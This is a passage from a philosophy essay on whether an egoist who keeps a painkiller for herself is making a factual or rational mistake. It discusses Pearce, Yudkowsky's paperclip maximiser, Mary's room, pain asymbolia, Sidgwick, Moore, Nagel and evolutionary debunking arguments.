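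The theory also removes a common objection to torturing one person for the pleasure of others, which Pearce, who cares most about ending suffering, may not like. We ordinarily object because the victim gets nothing in return, and Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was fundamental. If there is only one individual, the victim also enjoys the pleasure. Gómez Emilsson suggests that people who identify with consciousness as a whole might accept dreadful suffering now in exchange for enormous happiness later, though he admits that this sounds insane to anyone in the middle of a cluster headache. He thinks empty individualism has the opposite implication, because if a moment of agony is the whole existence of whoever is in it, nothing afterwards can compensate them.

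### Jill's pension

Pearce's comparison with prudence, like verse 97, begins from the fact that we can't feel future suffering now. In the comments on HedWeb, he imagines Jill deciding whether to raid her savings. She can't feel the preferences of "Pensioner Jill", her namesake and distant successor, who would strongly prefer not to be destitute. In his other example, Jill has slaves, and she can't feel their preferences either. He thinks that if it is irrational to rob the pensioner on the grounds that her wishes aren't felt now, it must be irrational to ignore the slaves on the same grounds.

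An egoist can reply, much as she did to the comparison with the hangover, that the pensioner will be her and the stranger won't. Pearce has to show that this difference is unimportant, and the fact that we can't access other people's feelings doesn't show that.

David Pearce's view of personal identity might support the claim that self-favouring is a mistake. Commenting as davidpearce, he says that Jane gives strong weight to her successor tomorrow, less to her successor in thirty years, and hardly any to the cow. He thinks she would be less prone to such biases if she fully accepted Parfit's view or had taken Nagel's "view from nowhere" to heart. In the podcast, he says that you are a different person from your namesake who went to bed last night, but that life would be unlivable without the fiction that you are the same.

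Jane's weights are almost exactly those that follow from Parfit's Moderate Claim, which is a problem for Pearce. Tomorrow's Jane will share nearly all her memories and plans, the Jane of thirty years' time will share far fewer, and the cow will share none. If Jane scaled her concern to the strength of these connections, she might end up with the same weights that Pearce attributes to bias. To reject those weights, he needs the Extreme Claim, but then Jill has no special reason to care about the pensioner either.

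At that point the comparison loses what made it persuasive. It was meant to show that ignoring a stranger is just as bad as robbing one's own pension, which is plainly irrational. But robbing the pension seems plainly irrational only while we think of the pensioner as Jill. If the pensioner is really someone else, Jill is stealing from an old woman rather than being foolish. Pearce asks a critic whether a person who robs her own pension fund is irrational or "an even bigger bastard", and the question may be more apt than he intended. Parfit's answer was that great imprudence is morally wrong. He described a boy who starts smoking and cares no more about the man he will be in fifty years than about a stranger, and thought we should criticise the boy in much the way we criticise people who harm others.

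So the comparison can show that neglecting a stranger is like neglecting one's own future, but not whether both are factual mistakes or moral wrongs. Gómez Emilsson adds a third possibility, that people care more about their own future experiences largely because those experiences seem more intense to them, not because of any view about who owns them. If he is right, a vivid sense of what the stranger is going through will do much more to change Ruth's mind than arguments about personal identity.

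## Arguments from knowledge of experience: whether grasping another's pain means caring about it

If a vivid sense of the stranger's pain is a kind of knowledge, then Ruth lacks that knowledge, and Pearce may have found her mistake after all. He falls back on this argument when critics press him about viewpoints, and it is the better of the two. Ruth may be right that the stranger's pain is 9 and her own is 3, yet know very little about what those numbers measure, just as a man deaf from birth can say that a trumpet is louder than a flute without knowing how either sounds.

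### Pearce's standard of accuracy

Pearce admits that sociopaths know their victims suffer. But he thinks knowledge of another mind comes in degrees, and he proposes a "criterion of representational adequacy" for judging it. He distinguishes representing a mind's formal properties, by which he seems to mean the sort of thing a scientist could write down, from representing how its experiences feel. A sociopath may be good at representing the formal properties but bad at representing the feelings.

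Pearce, posting as davidpearce, applied the standard to someone who enjoys watching simpler creatures squirm. He argued that the sight releases opioids in the onlooker's brain, which make the scene seem pleasant to him although the victim's experience is not. Nobody enjoys uncontrollable panic, so on this view a person who finds another's panic enjoyable has misrepresented it. Pearce compared this to stimulating the right part of the brain with an electrode, which can make everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning.

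But people can enjoy a thing without thinking it enjoyable for everyone involved. A cricket supporter delights in the other side's collapse without imagining that the batsmen are enjoying it. Similarly, a sadist wants his victim to be terrified. His pleasure depends on recognising the terror for what it is, and he would feel cheated if he found out that the victim was enjoying himself.

Ruth ignores the stranger's pain rather than enjoying it, and Pearce has a separate argument about indifference. He thinks that being disturbing is part of what agony is, so nobody could fully understand an agony and be indifferent to it. He doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense, and he concludes that anyone who thinks another person's agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it adequately. The first-person sentence does sound very odd, but "He's in agony, but it doesn't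 matter to me" sounds quite normal, which is a problem for his argument.

Pearce bases his idea of a mind that would pass his test on people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which someone who sees another person touched or hurt feels it on her own body. He imagines a general form of the condition, in which a mind would feel a copy of every pain and pleasure it encountered. He says such a being couldn't run a slaughterhouse or a death camp, because harming others would be like harming itself. It might still do harm if it were too stupid to work out what was best for everyone, but a superintelligence wouldn't have that limitation.

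Pearce is less hopeful about ordinary people who learn to read each other's minds. He expects brain scanners to make a sort of telepathy possible, and thinks most of us would find it traumatic because our private thoughts about each other are so often unkind. Most relationships, he thinks, would end in acrimony. Knowing another person's mind better can therefore make us like them less, so Pearce has to rely on something special about pain and pleasure.

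His chapter also discusses MDMA (ecstasy), which can make people feel that they love the whole world. Someone who has just taken it cares deeply about strangers without having learned anything about them. A change in the brain can therefore make a person kinder without making her better informed, so if Pearce's synaesthete is kind, knowledge may not be the reason.

### Understanding without feeling

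Yudkowsky found this argument exasperating. He thinks that a feeling such as happiness contains an instruction to pursue it, written in a code that the brain's owner can't read. She notices only that happiness seems compelling, and she takes this for a fact about happiness that anyone who understood it would see. When she imagines another mind understanding happiness, she uses her own mind to do so, and therefore imagines that the other mind feels the same pull. A mind that could read the code wouldn't have to obey it, because it could understand how happiness works without feeling that pull.

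Yudkowsky measures how well an agent understands the world by how little the world surprises it. On the usual view, knowing something means being able to rule out some of the ways the world might have been. His paperclip maximiser can even explain why philosophers write papers claiming that feelings are beyond description. It has ruled out every possibility but one, so he thinks it has nothing left to understand.

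Another contributor to the thread imagined a paperclip maximiser that is bad with machinery but very good with people. It finds a stash of wire and becomes the therapist and life coach of a small village, where people make paperclips by hand in return for its advice on their personal problems. To succeed, it would need to know a good deal about the villagers' sorrows, but it would not need to care about them.

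One commenter asked whether a machine that knew every response to every injury would thereby know that pain *hurts*. Pearce thinks it wouldn't, because understanding what it is like to be a bat means knowing how echolocation feels from the inside, and you can't learn that by predicting the bat's behaviour. Yudkowsky replies that people who can't explain why happiness feels so compelling shouldn't be confident that he is wrong. That is fair, but it is also a reason for him to be less confident in his own view.

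He also argues that Pearce's idea of knowledge proves too much. If nobody can know what a feeling is like without acting on it, then Pearce can't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximiser, because he doesn't make paperclips. Another commenter parodied Pearce's argument by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their ineffable appeal.

Pearce can say that an ordinary paperclip maximiser feels nothing, so it has no feelings for us to be ignorant of. He accepts that if a sentient one had an experience that made paperclips seem supremely valuable, humans would be ignorant of that experience until they added the necessary circuits to their brains. But he doubts that such an experience exists, because he can't see how anything could matter without pleasure or pain. When he tried to imagine a mind that felt both kinds of value, he couldn't say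 how it would choose between them and admitted that he was floundering.

The difficulty also arises with human compulsions. If a psychiatrist understood perfectly how urgent hand-washing felt to a patient who feels compelled to wash forty times a day, would she have to wash too? Pearce could say that she would want to relieve the man's distress, not share his habit, because the distress is what is bad. That seems right, and it makes the objection less damaging to a claim about pain than to one about desires in general. But Pearce must then say that understanding commits us to acting on some feelings and not others, and how well we understand them can't explain the difference.

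One commenter argued that a paperclip maximiser clever enough to predict a person in detail would have to run a working copy of her, and that the copy would really suffer. The machine would then contain pain, but that would not mean the machine itself felt it. The copy would have no control over what the machine did, and the machine would carry on making paperclips. Pearce would want the same unified self to feel the pain and make the decisions. The pain might then be impossible to ignore, but that would be because of how the mind was wired, and a mind with the same information might be wired differently.

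### What Mary learns

One participant pointed out that Pearce's argument treats two claims as one: that someone must feel a pain to know all the facts about it, and that no one could feel a pain without being moved by it. Pearce needs both claims to be true.

The best-known argument that experience teaches us facts beyond the physical ones comes from the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. In 1982 he described Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned everything the physical sciences can teach about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

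Pearce tells a similar story about a tribe of rationalists who have been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences and becomes convinced that they are profoundly important. He is right, but he can't explain why, and he sounds mad to the others. Pearce thinks a sighted idiot has more visual intelligence than the cleverest blind sage.

For Mary's case to bear on Ruth's, Mary should be an expert on pain. Some people are born unable to feel it. According to Aydede, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a review of the philosopher Nikola Grahek's book of the same name, they have to learn which sensations are signs of injury, and most die before they are thirty. Suppose one of them becomes the world's leading authority on pain, has an operation that cures her, and then stubs her toe. If Jackson was right, she discovers that pain feels like *this*, a fact that Yudkowsky's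 maximiser doesn't know.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, but doesn't learn a new fact. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling doesn't discover a further truth about bicycles by learning to ride one. If Nemirow and Lewis are right, an unfeeling superintelligence could know every truth about pain and lack only an ability, so Pearce could call it limited but not factually mistaken.

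Other philosophers think that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, as Perry did when he realised that the shopper with the torn sack was himself. This view would support Pearce's argument better, because Perry's discovery immediately changed his behaviour, though only because he already wanted to stop the mess. Jackson eventually gave up his conclusion, and philosophers still disagree about what Mary learns.

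Ruth is an easier case because she knows what pain is like. Suppose she broke three ribs last winter and remembers the pain clearly. She then has the relevant knowledge, whether it is knowledge of a fact or an ability. Some people in her position would be quicker to hand over the dose, but others would say that they had managed without a painkiller and he could too.

Pearce would answer that a memory of pain is a feeble copy, and it certainly hurts less. On his account, a completely faithful representation of a pain captures every element of the experience, so it would be another pain just like it. But we don't normally require a representation to share the properties of what it represents. We don't expect an accurate thought about a fire to be hot. If accuracy required shared properties, nobody could remember agony accurately without being in agony.

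### Pain that doesn't bother the person who feels it

Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics, and who doesn't want to be rid of it. Some philosophers deny that such a state would be pain, but neurologists have met patients who seem rather like him. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind 2023) reviews the reports of pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows damage to certain parts of the brain. These patients smile or laugh when doctors prick them or squeeze their tendons, and often offer another part of the body for more. One patient in the 1930s said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

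The patients seem to notice when a stimulus becomes painful. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues measured this in three of them. On average, they reported pain at 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of three was probably too small to reveal a modest one. The gap between the level at which they reported pain and the level they could no longer tolerate was more than 600 per cent greater than in the comparison group.

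Grahek thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation, which has a location and a distinctive quality, with an unpleasantness that makes us want it to stop. He believed that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. As Aydede explains, Grahek distinguished them from patients who have had morphine or a lobotomy, who still find their pain unpleasant and complain bitterly when someone draws their attention to it, but otherwise don't worry about it.

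Grahek's reading does little to weaken Pearce's claim, which is about agony. If the unpleasantness is missing, these patients aren't in agony. They have lost the motive to pull away, but they have also lost the unpleasantness that Pearce says has a motive built into it. Aydede suspects that the unpleasantness of pain is essentially a readiness to move, which would also support Pearce's claim. Another patient in Grahek's book, who had damage to a different part of the brain, would support it too. When researchers aimed a laser at his hand, he had a feeling that he couldn't describe and wouldn't call hot, burning or painful, but it was clearly unpleasant and he wanted to avoid it. Not everyone accepts this as unpleasantness without pain, because he may have had a pain that he couldn't locate.

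Colin Klein offers a rival reading that is more awkward for Pearce. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, he argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He thinks their indifference is evidence about the relationship between a pain and the person who has it, not about the nature of pain. Berthier's patients provide some support for this, since they also failed to react properly when doctors threatened to punch them or put needles in their eyes, even though the threats caused no pain.

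If Klein is right, a pain moves its owner because she already cares about her body. Almost everyone has this concern, so we notice its role only when a brain injury removes it. Ruth cares about her own body but perhaps not about the stranger's. If so, she might feel an exact copy of his pain, know that it came from his ribs, and be as untroubled as a patient who smiles at the needle. This goes well beyond the evidence from the patients, since the pains they ignored were their own. But the example describes how someone could be indifferent to a pain without misrepresenting it.

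All this assumes that the patients were in pain, which Griffith and Kind doubt. Many of them also had trouble understanding language, so their answers to questions about pain are hard to interpret. In 1928, one patient told her doctors that a prick hurt, then said that she didn't know what it really was and that maybe her heart hurt. In a study from 1948, two patients repeatedly denied that a pin hurt, even when it drew blood. Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some patients had no difficulty with language, and that one rigorously documented case would be enough to show that two abilities are separable. They also mention more common conditions, such as depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves and may be less troubled by pain. There is too little evidence to choose between these readings. If Griffith and Kind are right, these cases don't show whether people can feel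 pain without minding it, so Pearce can't use them either.

One of Pearce's own examples, about pleasure rather than pain, is awkward for his argument. He told Yudkowsky that heroin is said to bring bliss without desire, and that drugs targeting the right parts of the brain can separate pleasure from motivation altogether. If bliss needn't motivate the person who feels it, it isn't obvious why agony must. Oddly, Yudkowsky was the one who defended the link, doubting that a state would still be happiness if the person had no preference for repeating it. But he was talking about the person who has the feeling, and he didn't think that anyone who understood her would have to share her preference.

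### Feeling a pain as one's own

Suppose Pearce is right that Ruth can't fully know the stranger's pain without feeling it, and can't feel it without wanting it to stop. Suppose also that Ruth, who is still a complete egoist, has a perfect form of mirror-touch synaesthesia. While she is in the hut with the stranger, she feels a pain of 9 in her own ribs, as well as the 3 in her ankle. If she goes out to the porch, the copied pain stops, but the cold causes her a discomfort of 1.

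| What Ruth does | What she then feels | What the stranger feels |
|---|---|---|
| Gives him the dose | 3 | 0 |
| Takes it, and it works only on her ankle | 9 | 9 |
| Takes it, and it works on the copied pain too | 0 | 9 |
| Takes it and waits on the porch | 1 | 9 |

If she can choose only between the first two rows, she gives him the dose, and neglecting him is like neglecting herself. But she gives it to him to get rid of a pain in her own ribs. If the painkiller works on that pain too, or if she can use the porch, she keeps the dose. In the third row, her new sensitivity gives her more reason to take the dose than she had before, since she is in more pain.

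Pearce imagines a superintelligence that grasps every perspective within its reach, so it couldn't get away from another's pain by leaving, as the woman in the hut can. An egoistic superintelligence might still want to switch off its ability to grasp those perspectives. Pearce would presumably say that it was choosing ignorance, but the woman who walks out after an hour with the stranger's pain still knows exactly what she is leaving him with.

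It is also doubtful whether feeling the pain this way would be accurate. davidpearce imagined a psychopath who could represent another person's perspective "as though it were literally his own", but it isn't his own. If the feeling in Ruth's ribs convinced her that they were broken, she would have a false belief and might treat herself instead of the stranger. A complete and accurate representation of the pain would include the fact that it is the stranger's, which is what an egoist cares about.

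Pearce's final step is from one's own pain to everyone's. If your hand is in the fire, he says, you pull it out without first working out how to derive an "ought" from an "is". He thinks an "ought" is built into the experience, roughly that I ought not to be in this dreadful state. By extension, a full-spectrum superintelligence might likewise act to stop all the suffering it could reach.

Pearce knows that this sort of extension is risky. Shortly beforehand, he warns that even if everybody seeks happiness, it doesn't follow that everybody seeks happiness for all, and he mentions Genghis Khan. He believes that a mind which grasped every first-person perspective would seek happiness for all. But the demand built into the stranger's pain is about the stranger. Ruth can perfectly grasp that *he* ought not to be in that state, or at least that it seems so to him. She may also feel some pull to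 help. But people resist even the pull of their own pain when they run marathons or go to the dentist, so she could resist a fainter one. If the pull led her to give his pain a weight of 0.3, that pain would count as 2.7, and she would still keep the dose.

Pearce also offers a way to reach equal weight without empathy: an agent could follow the rule that, other things being equal, one should satisfy the stronger preference. He thinks perfect empathy and this rule would lead to the same choices. Perhaps they would for an agent who had accepted the rule. But Ruth could know how strong both preferences were, by feeling them as well as by comparing the numbers, and still ask what reason she has to follow the rule.

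## Arguments from normative facts: whether the egoist is wrong about reasons

Ruth's question has a right answer if there are facts about what people have reason to do. A reason to relieve a pain because it is one's own is agent-relative, since it refers back to the person who has the reason. A reason to relieve a pain simply because it hurts is agent-neutral, and anyone who can help has it. If all reasons are agent-neutral, an egoist who thinks that her own pain gives her a special reason to act has a false belief about what matters, even if she is right about everything else in the hut. This would be a factual error of a sort, though learning more about the stranger's injuries would not correct it.

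### Sidgwick's two egoists

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, distinguishes two kinds of egoist. The first says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. A utilitarian can reply that his happiness can't then be a more important part of the universal good than anyone else's equal happiness, which may lead him to accept everyone's happiness as his goal. The second says only that he ought to make his own happiness his ultimate end. Sidgwick sees no way to reason him out of this, because nobody can prove that the difference between his own happiness and another person's isn't all-important *for him*.

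A utilitarian can still appeal to the second man's interests. Ruth may need the stranger's help to get down the mountain tomorrow, so it would be prudent to stay on good terms with him. But Sidgwick points out that this gives her a reason to be kind only as a means to her own happiness. She would lose that reason if she heard that a helicopter was coming at dawn.

In his last chapter, Sidgwick explains why he takes the second egoist seriously. He thinks the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with the quality of her own existence in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's. He can't see how to prove that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate aim. He partly agrees with the egoist, because he thinks it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness, but he also thinks it is reasonable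 to aim at everyone's. He calls this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

The two principles would agree if something guaranteed that good conduct also served the agent's own interests. According to Schultz, in a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, a 2014 book on Sidgwick by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, this is why Sidgwick devoted so much of his life to research on the paranormal. He hoped to find evidence for a more rational form of religion. If a god rewarded generosity, Ruth would be mistaken to keep the dose, but her mistake would be about her own interests.

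### Moore's contradiction

G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, thought he had let the egoist off too lightly. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, argues that Ruth's relief either is good in itself or isn't. If it isn't, she has no reason to pursue it. If it is, then it is part of the universal good, and everyone else has as much reason to pursue it as she has, so far as they can do so without giving up something more valuable. Adding "for me" can't change this. Moore considers four things that she might mean by it:

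- The relief will belong only to her. But then it is rational for her to aim at it only if her having it is part of the universal good.
- It is the only thing she ought to aim at. This could be true only if looking after herself were the best way for her to increase the universal good, as it might be if everyone on a climb checked her own rope.
- It is what she wants or thinks good. In that case she may be thinking wrongly.
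- It is especially fitting that she should pursue what will be hers. Then this fittingness must itself be part of the universal good.

Moore concludes that an egoist who calls her happiness *the* ultimate end must mean that it is the only good thing. If she adds that the same goes for everybody, she is saying that a vast number of different things are each the only good thing.

Broad's *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942) describes an egoist who admits that another person's experience is just as good as a precisely similar experience of her own. Denying this would be a very serious mistake, but she denies only that she has a duty to produce good experiences regardless of who will have them. She accepts that other people have no such duty towards her. Her view conflicts with one of Sidgwick's axioms, that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, but she can reject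 the axiom without contradicting herself. Moore assumed that there must be one state of affairs at which everybody ought to aim, which an egoist denies.

Broad adds that Moore's argument would work equally well against the view that each of us has duties only to other people, which is impractical but not contradictory. That view also gives every person a different ultimate end, since Ruth should aim at the good of everyone except Ruth, and the stranger at the good of everyone except himself.

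Broad thinks a safer argument against egoism is available to people who find it self-evident that the right act is always the one that does the most good. Ruth can relieve her own pain of 3 or a stranger's pain of 9, and these people can reject a theory that tells her to relieve her own. But most people don't really believe that the right act is always the one that does the most good. If the choice were between the stranger and Ruth's mother, whose pain was 7, few of us would blame Ruth for giving the dose to her mother. Broad calls the ordinary view "self-referential altruism", the view that we owe more to our parents, children, friends and benefactors than to strangers because of how they are related to us. People who hold this view can still condemn the egoist as immoral, and Broad says that common sense does so out of hand, but they already accept that a person's reasons can depend on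 who she is.

Broad also doubts that anyone would become an egoist of this kind without first believing that nobody can act unselfishly. He thinks this psychological belief is false. If he is right, these egoists have made an ordinary factual error, and correcting it might change what they do. But it needn't change what Ruth does, since she may already know that people can act unselfishly.

### Nagel's charge of solipsism

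Pearce's charge that egoism is solipsistic has a more careful version in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel didn't suggest that egoists doubt the existence of other minds. He thought that their practical reasoning was inconsistent with regarding other people as fully real. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If Ruth sees herself as one person among others who are equally real, she must be able to make in the third person any judgement that she makes about herself. The only thing she leaves out is which of these people she is.
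2. When she judges that she has a reason to take the dose, she isn't merely describing herself. She accepts a justification for taking it, and this tends to move her.
3. So when she judges in the third person that Ruth has a reason to take the dose, she should accept the same justification.
4. If the reason is purely agent-relative, she doesn't. "Ruth has a reason to relieve Ruth's pain" leaves her unmoved until she adds "and I am Ruth".
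5. An essential part of her first-person judgement is therefore missing from the third-person one. Nagel calls this practical solipsism.

Nagel concluded that every genuine reason must be agent-neutral. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter in Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, explains the fourth step. If the judgement moves Ruth only once she adds who she is, the impersonal justification can't be what moves her. Piper also thinks we need to re-examine the second step, which Nagel uses to show that practical solipsism is a real condition and not just a way of talking.

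An egoist might resist Nagel's argument by comparing the case to chess. A player can accept that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her bishop, and is justified in taking it, without wanting him to take it or doubting that he is real. In the same way, Ruth can agree that the stranger would be justified in grabbing the dose while she holds on to it. Her judgments about what each person is justified in doing stay the same whichever standpoint she takes. Nagel needs her also to want the stranger to get the dose, and an egoist will say that accepting the stranger's justification doesn't commit her to wanting that.

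The difference that "I am Ruth" makes isn't suspicious either, since "I am the shopper with the torn sack" also made a difference to Perry. Nagel could reply that Perry already wanted the mess to stop, whoever was making it, and that learning he was the shopper only showed him how to stop it, whereas "I am Ruth" determines what Ruth wants. This contrast is real, but it is the contrast between an altruist and an egoist, and calling it solipsism doesn't show that the egoist has made a mistake.

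According to Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Nagel gave up the argument because of the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon's criticism of it in 1974. *Practical objectivity, freedom and a realistic autonomy*, a chapter in a study of Nagel's philosophy, says he began to revise his account of reasons as early as the preface to *The Possibility of Altruism*. In that book, as Korsgaard explains, he had held that every subjective reason must have an objective counterpart, so that whatever is good for me is also good absolutely. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he had accepted that some reasons belong only to the person who has them. For example, a man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but other people need not have any reason to want him to reach the top.

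Nagel made an exception for pain. He thought someone in severe pain can set aside the fact that the pain is his without finding it any less dreadful, and that it therefore gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. This later view still counts against Ruth if she believes the pain in the stranger's ribs gives her no reason at all. It doesn't show that she should weigh the two pains equally, because she might have an agent-neutral reason to relieve each and a further reason of her own to relieve hers.

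Thomas, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to revive the original argument. He imagines an omniscient being that isn't tied to any particular point of view and controls the bodies of two people, A and B. It knows everything about their experiences, including that A feels like A and B feels like B, and it has no reason to favour either. Then it jumps into A's mind. It already knew that A has the experience of being A, though "I am A" may seem like an important discovery. Thomas concludes that "it's mine" adds no information and so can't create a reason.

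Lewis would have said that the being does learn something when it jumps, since his two gods know every truth about their world without knowing which god they are. But even if it learns nothing, it might acquire a reason by becoming A. A woman who adopts a child acquires reasons to look after him that don't come from discovering anything about him. Thomas also says that the being treats A and B equally because it has no reason to do otherwise. That doesn't give it a reason to help them both, and it could just as well ignore them both.

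### Whether evolution explains egoism away

Sidgwick could not choose between egoism and benevolence because both seemed self-evident to him. In a 2012 paper, "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason", de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to decide between them by asking where the two beliefs come from. They elaborated the argument in their book, from which Schultz quotes three conditions for trusting an intuition as much as we can trust any. Careful reflection should leave us convinced that the intuition is self-evident, other careful thinkers should agree independently, and there should be no plausible explanation of it as the product of a process that doesn't track the truth.

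De Lazari-Radek and Singer think egoism fails the third condition. Our ancestors left more descendants if they looked after themselves, whether or not they had more reason to care about themselves than about anyone else. People would therefore find egoism attractive even if it were false. Universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good is no more important than another's, is harder to explain this way, because people who make sacrifices for strangers usually have fewer surviving children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we recognise its truth by reasoning. Natural selection favoured the ability to reason because it helped our ancestors survive, but that ability was inseparable from the capacity to do advanced physics and to grasp moral truths that were of no use to their descendants.

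Evolution matters more to this argument than to Pearce's. Tim could dismiss it as irrelevant to whether our centred view of the world is an illusion, but if someone claims to know that she has special reasons to favour herself, it matters whether she would have believed this anyway. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the idea of a package is speculative. Evolution usually works piecemeal, and mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, so moral reasoning may be separate too.

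Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants them all this for the sake of argument but replies that their argument proves too much. Universal benevolence doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of, so a utilitarian has to add that suffering is bad, and hardly any moral belief is easier to explain by natural selection. The philosopher Sharon Street had asked readers to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would probably leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit egoism, we should also stop trusting our belief that pain is bad. Ruth would then have to treat the stranger's good as equal to her own without knowing whether his pain was bad for him.

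Kahane considers several replies a utilitarian might make and thinks that all of them would help the egoist too. A utilitarian might say that the belief that pain is bad survives rational reflection, whatever first made us hold it, but Sidgwick thought the same of egoism. She might instead give up the idea that facts about reasons are independent of our attitudes. The evolutionary origin of a belief would then not undermine it, but most people's attitudes are far from impartial, so universal benevolence would be very hard to defend.

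Pearce would presumably say that he doesn't have to trust a belief about pain, because anyone in agony can feel that it is bad. In a footnote, Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, but he distinguishes being directly aware of a pain from being directly aware of its badness. Our awareness of the pain doesn't protect our belief that it is bad from an evolutionary explanation. In any case, an egoist in pain will hardly deny that pain is bad, but Pearce also needs her to have an equal reason to relieve other people's pain.

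In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) doubts that evolution explains egoism. His example is Jack, who is too old to have more children and can help only one of three people: his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. An egoist would tell Jack to help himself. Ordinary morality may require him to help his mother, if she would benefit most. But natural selection would favour an inclination to help his daughter, who is the most likely of the three to pass on his genes. Hooker argues that an evolutionary explanation always compares one trait with another. Egoism might outcompete universal benevolence, but it would lose to a readiness to make sacrifices for one's descendants.

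In their reply, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) concede that egoism isn't quite what evolution would select. They recall the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he wouldn't lay down his life for his brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins, since we share about half our genes with a brother and an eighth with a cousin. But they point out that looking after oneself usually helps one's genes to spread, while being generous to strangers usually doesn't. The table uses Haldane's fractions as weights and leaves out friends and neighbours who might return a favour.

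| Whose good | Weight that selection would favour | Weight under egoism | Weight under universal benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A brother's or sister's | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| A first cousin's | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| A stranger's | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hooker is right that egoism doesn't match the second column, because an egoist gives her brother no weight. But the two columns differ only about relatives, and none of Ruth's relatives are in the hut. Between Ruth and a stranger, egoism gives exactly the weights that selection would favour. Evolution can therefore explain why it seems to Ruth that she may put herself first, even if it can't explain a general theory on which she should also put herself before her children. So Hooker's objection helps Ruth less than Kahane's, which would apply even if the match were perfect.

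Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that debunking arguments undermine either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither. He thinks benevolence is open to debunking too, and cites the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, who trace many moral judgements to emotional reactions that people justify afterwards. If they are right, impartial benevolence may appeal to us because of sympathy rather than a special power of reason. But his main objection is that debunking arguments are irrelevant on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own view. They think we can know that a principle is true simply by understanding and reflecting on it. If so, its history doesn't matter, and egoism should be judged in the same way.

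Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, had pointed out that our grasp of arithmetic also has an evolutionary explanation, yet nobody doubts for that reason that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied in 2016 that false beliefs about arithmetic would make a creature worse at surviving, whereas a creature with false moral beliefs might do very well. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it justifies little more than some suspicion of egoism. They call their own argument "persuasive but not decisive".

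Crisp has since moved some way towards them, though not because of the evolutionary argument. In Crisp (2025), *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which borrows the title of the 2012 paper, he still thinks egoism resists debunking at least as well as benevolence does, but he has come to doubt that self-interest is rational. He imagines two distant planets, one where rational beings throw away happiness for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish and attach no importance to who gets the happiness. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's, which suggests to him that value is a more secure basis for reasons than identity.

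The comparison is a little unfair to the egoist, because nobody on either planet is selfish. If the unselfish beings are rational, reason doesn't require people to favour themselves, and any egoist who says it does is wrong. A third planet, whose inhabitants each looked after themselves and wasted nothing they cared about, would be a better test of whether reason forbids favouring oneself. Crisp's positions still seem true to him, but he thinks he should suspend judgement because so many equally capable philosophers disagree.

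### Three people who keep the dose

If, as moral realists believe, there are facts about reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, whether an egoist is mistaken about them depends on what, if anything, she believes about reasons. Imagine three other people in Ruth's place, each with the same sprained ankle and the same stranger in the other bunk, who all take the dose. Vera believes that her relief matters more than the stranger's and that everyone, including the stranger, has reason to put her first. Martin believes that each person has most reason to put himself first. Nell just wants her ankle to stop hurting and has no opinion about reasons.

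| Person | If all reasons are impartial | If each person has most reason to favour himself or herself | If there are no facts about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Her belief is false | Her belief is false | Her belief isn't true |
| Martin | His belief is false | His belief is true | His belief isn't true |
| Nell | She has no false belief but acts against the balance of reasons | She has no false belief and acts on the balance of reasons | She has no false belief |

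Vera is wrong in every column, and Sidgwick's proof exposes her mistake. But correcting it may not change what she does, because she can adopt Martin's view instead. Sidgwick himself said that an egoist can avoid the proof by declining to claim that his happiness is part of the universal good.

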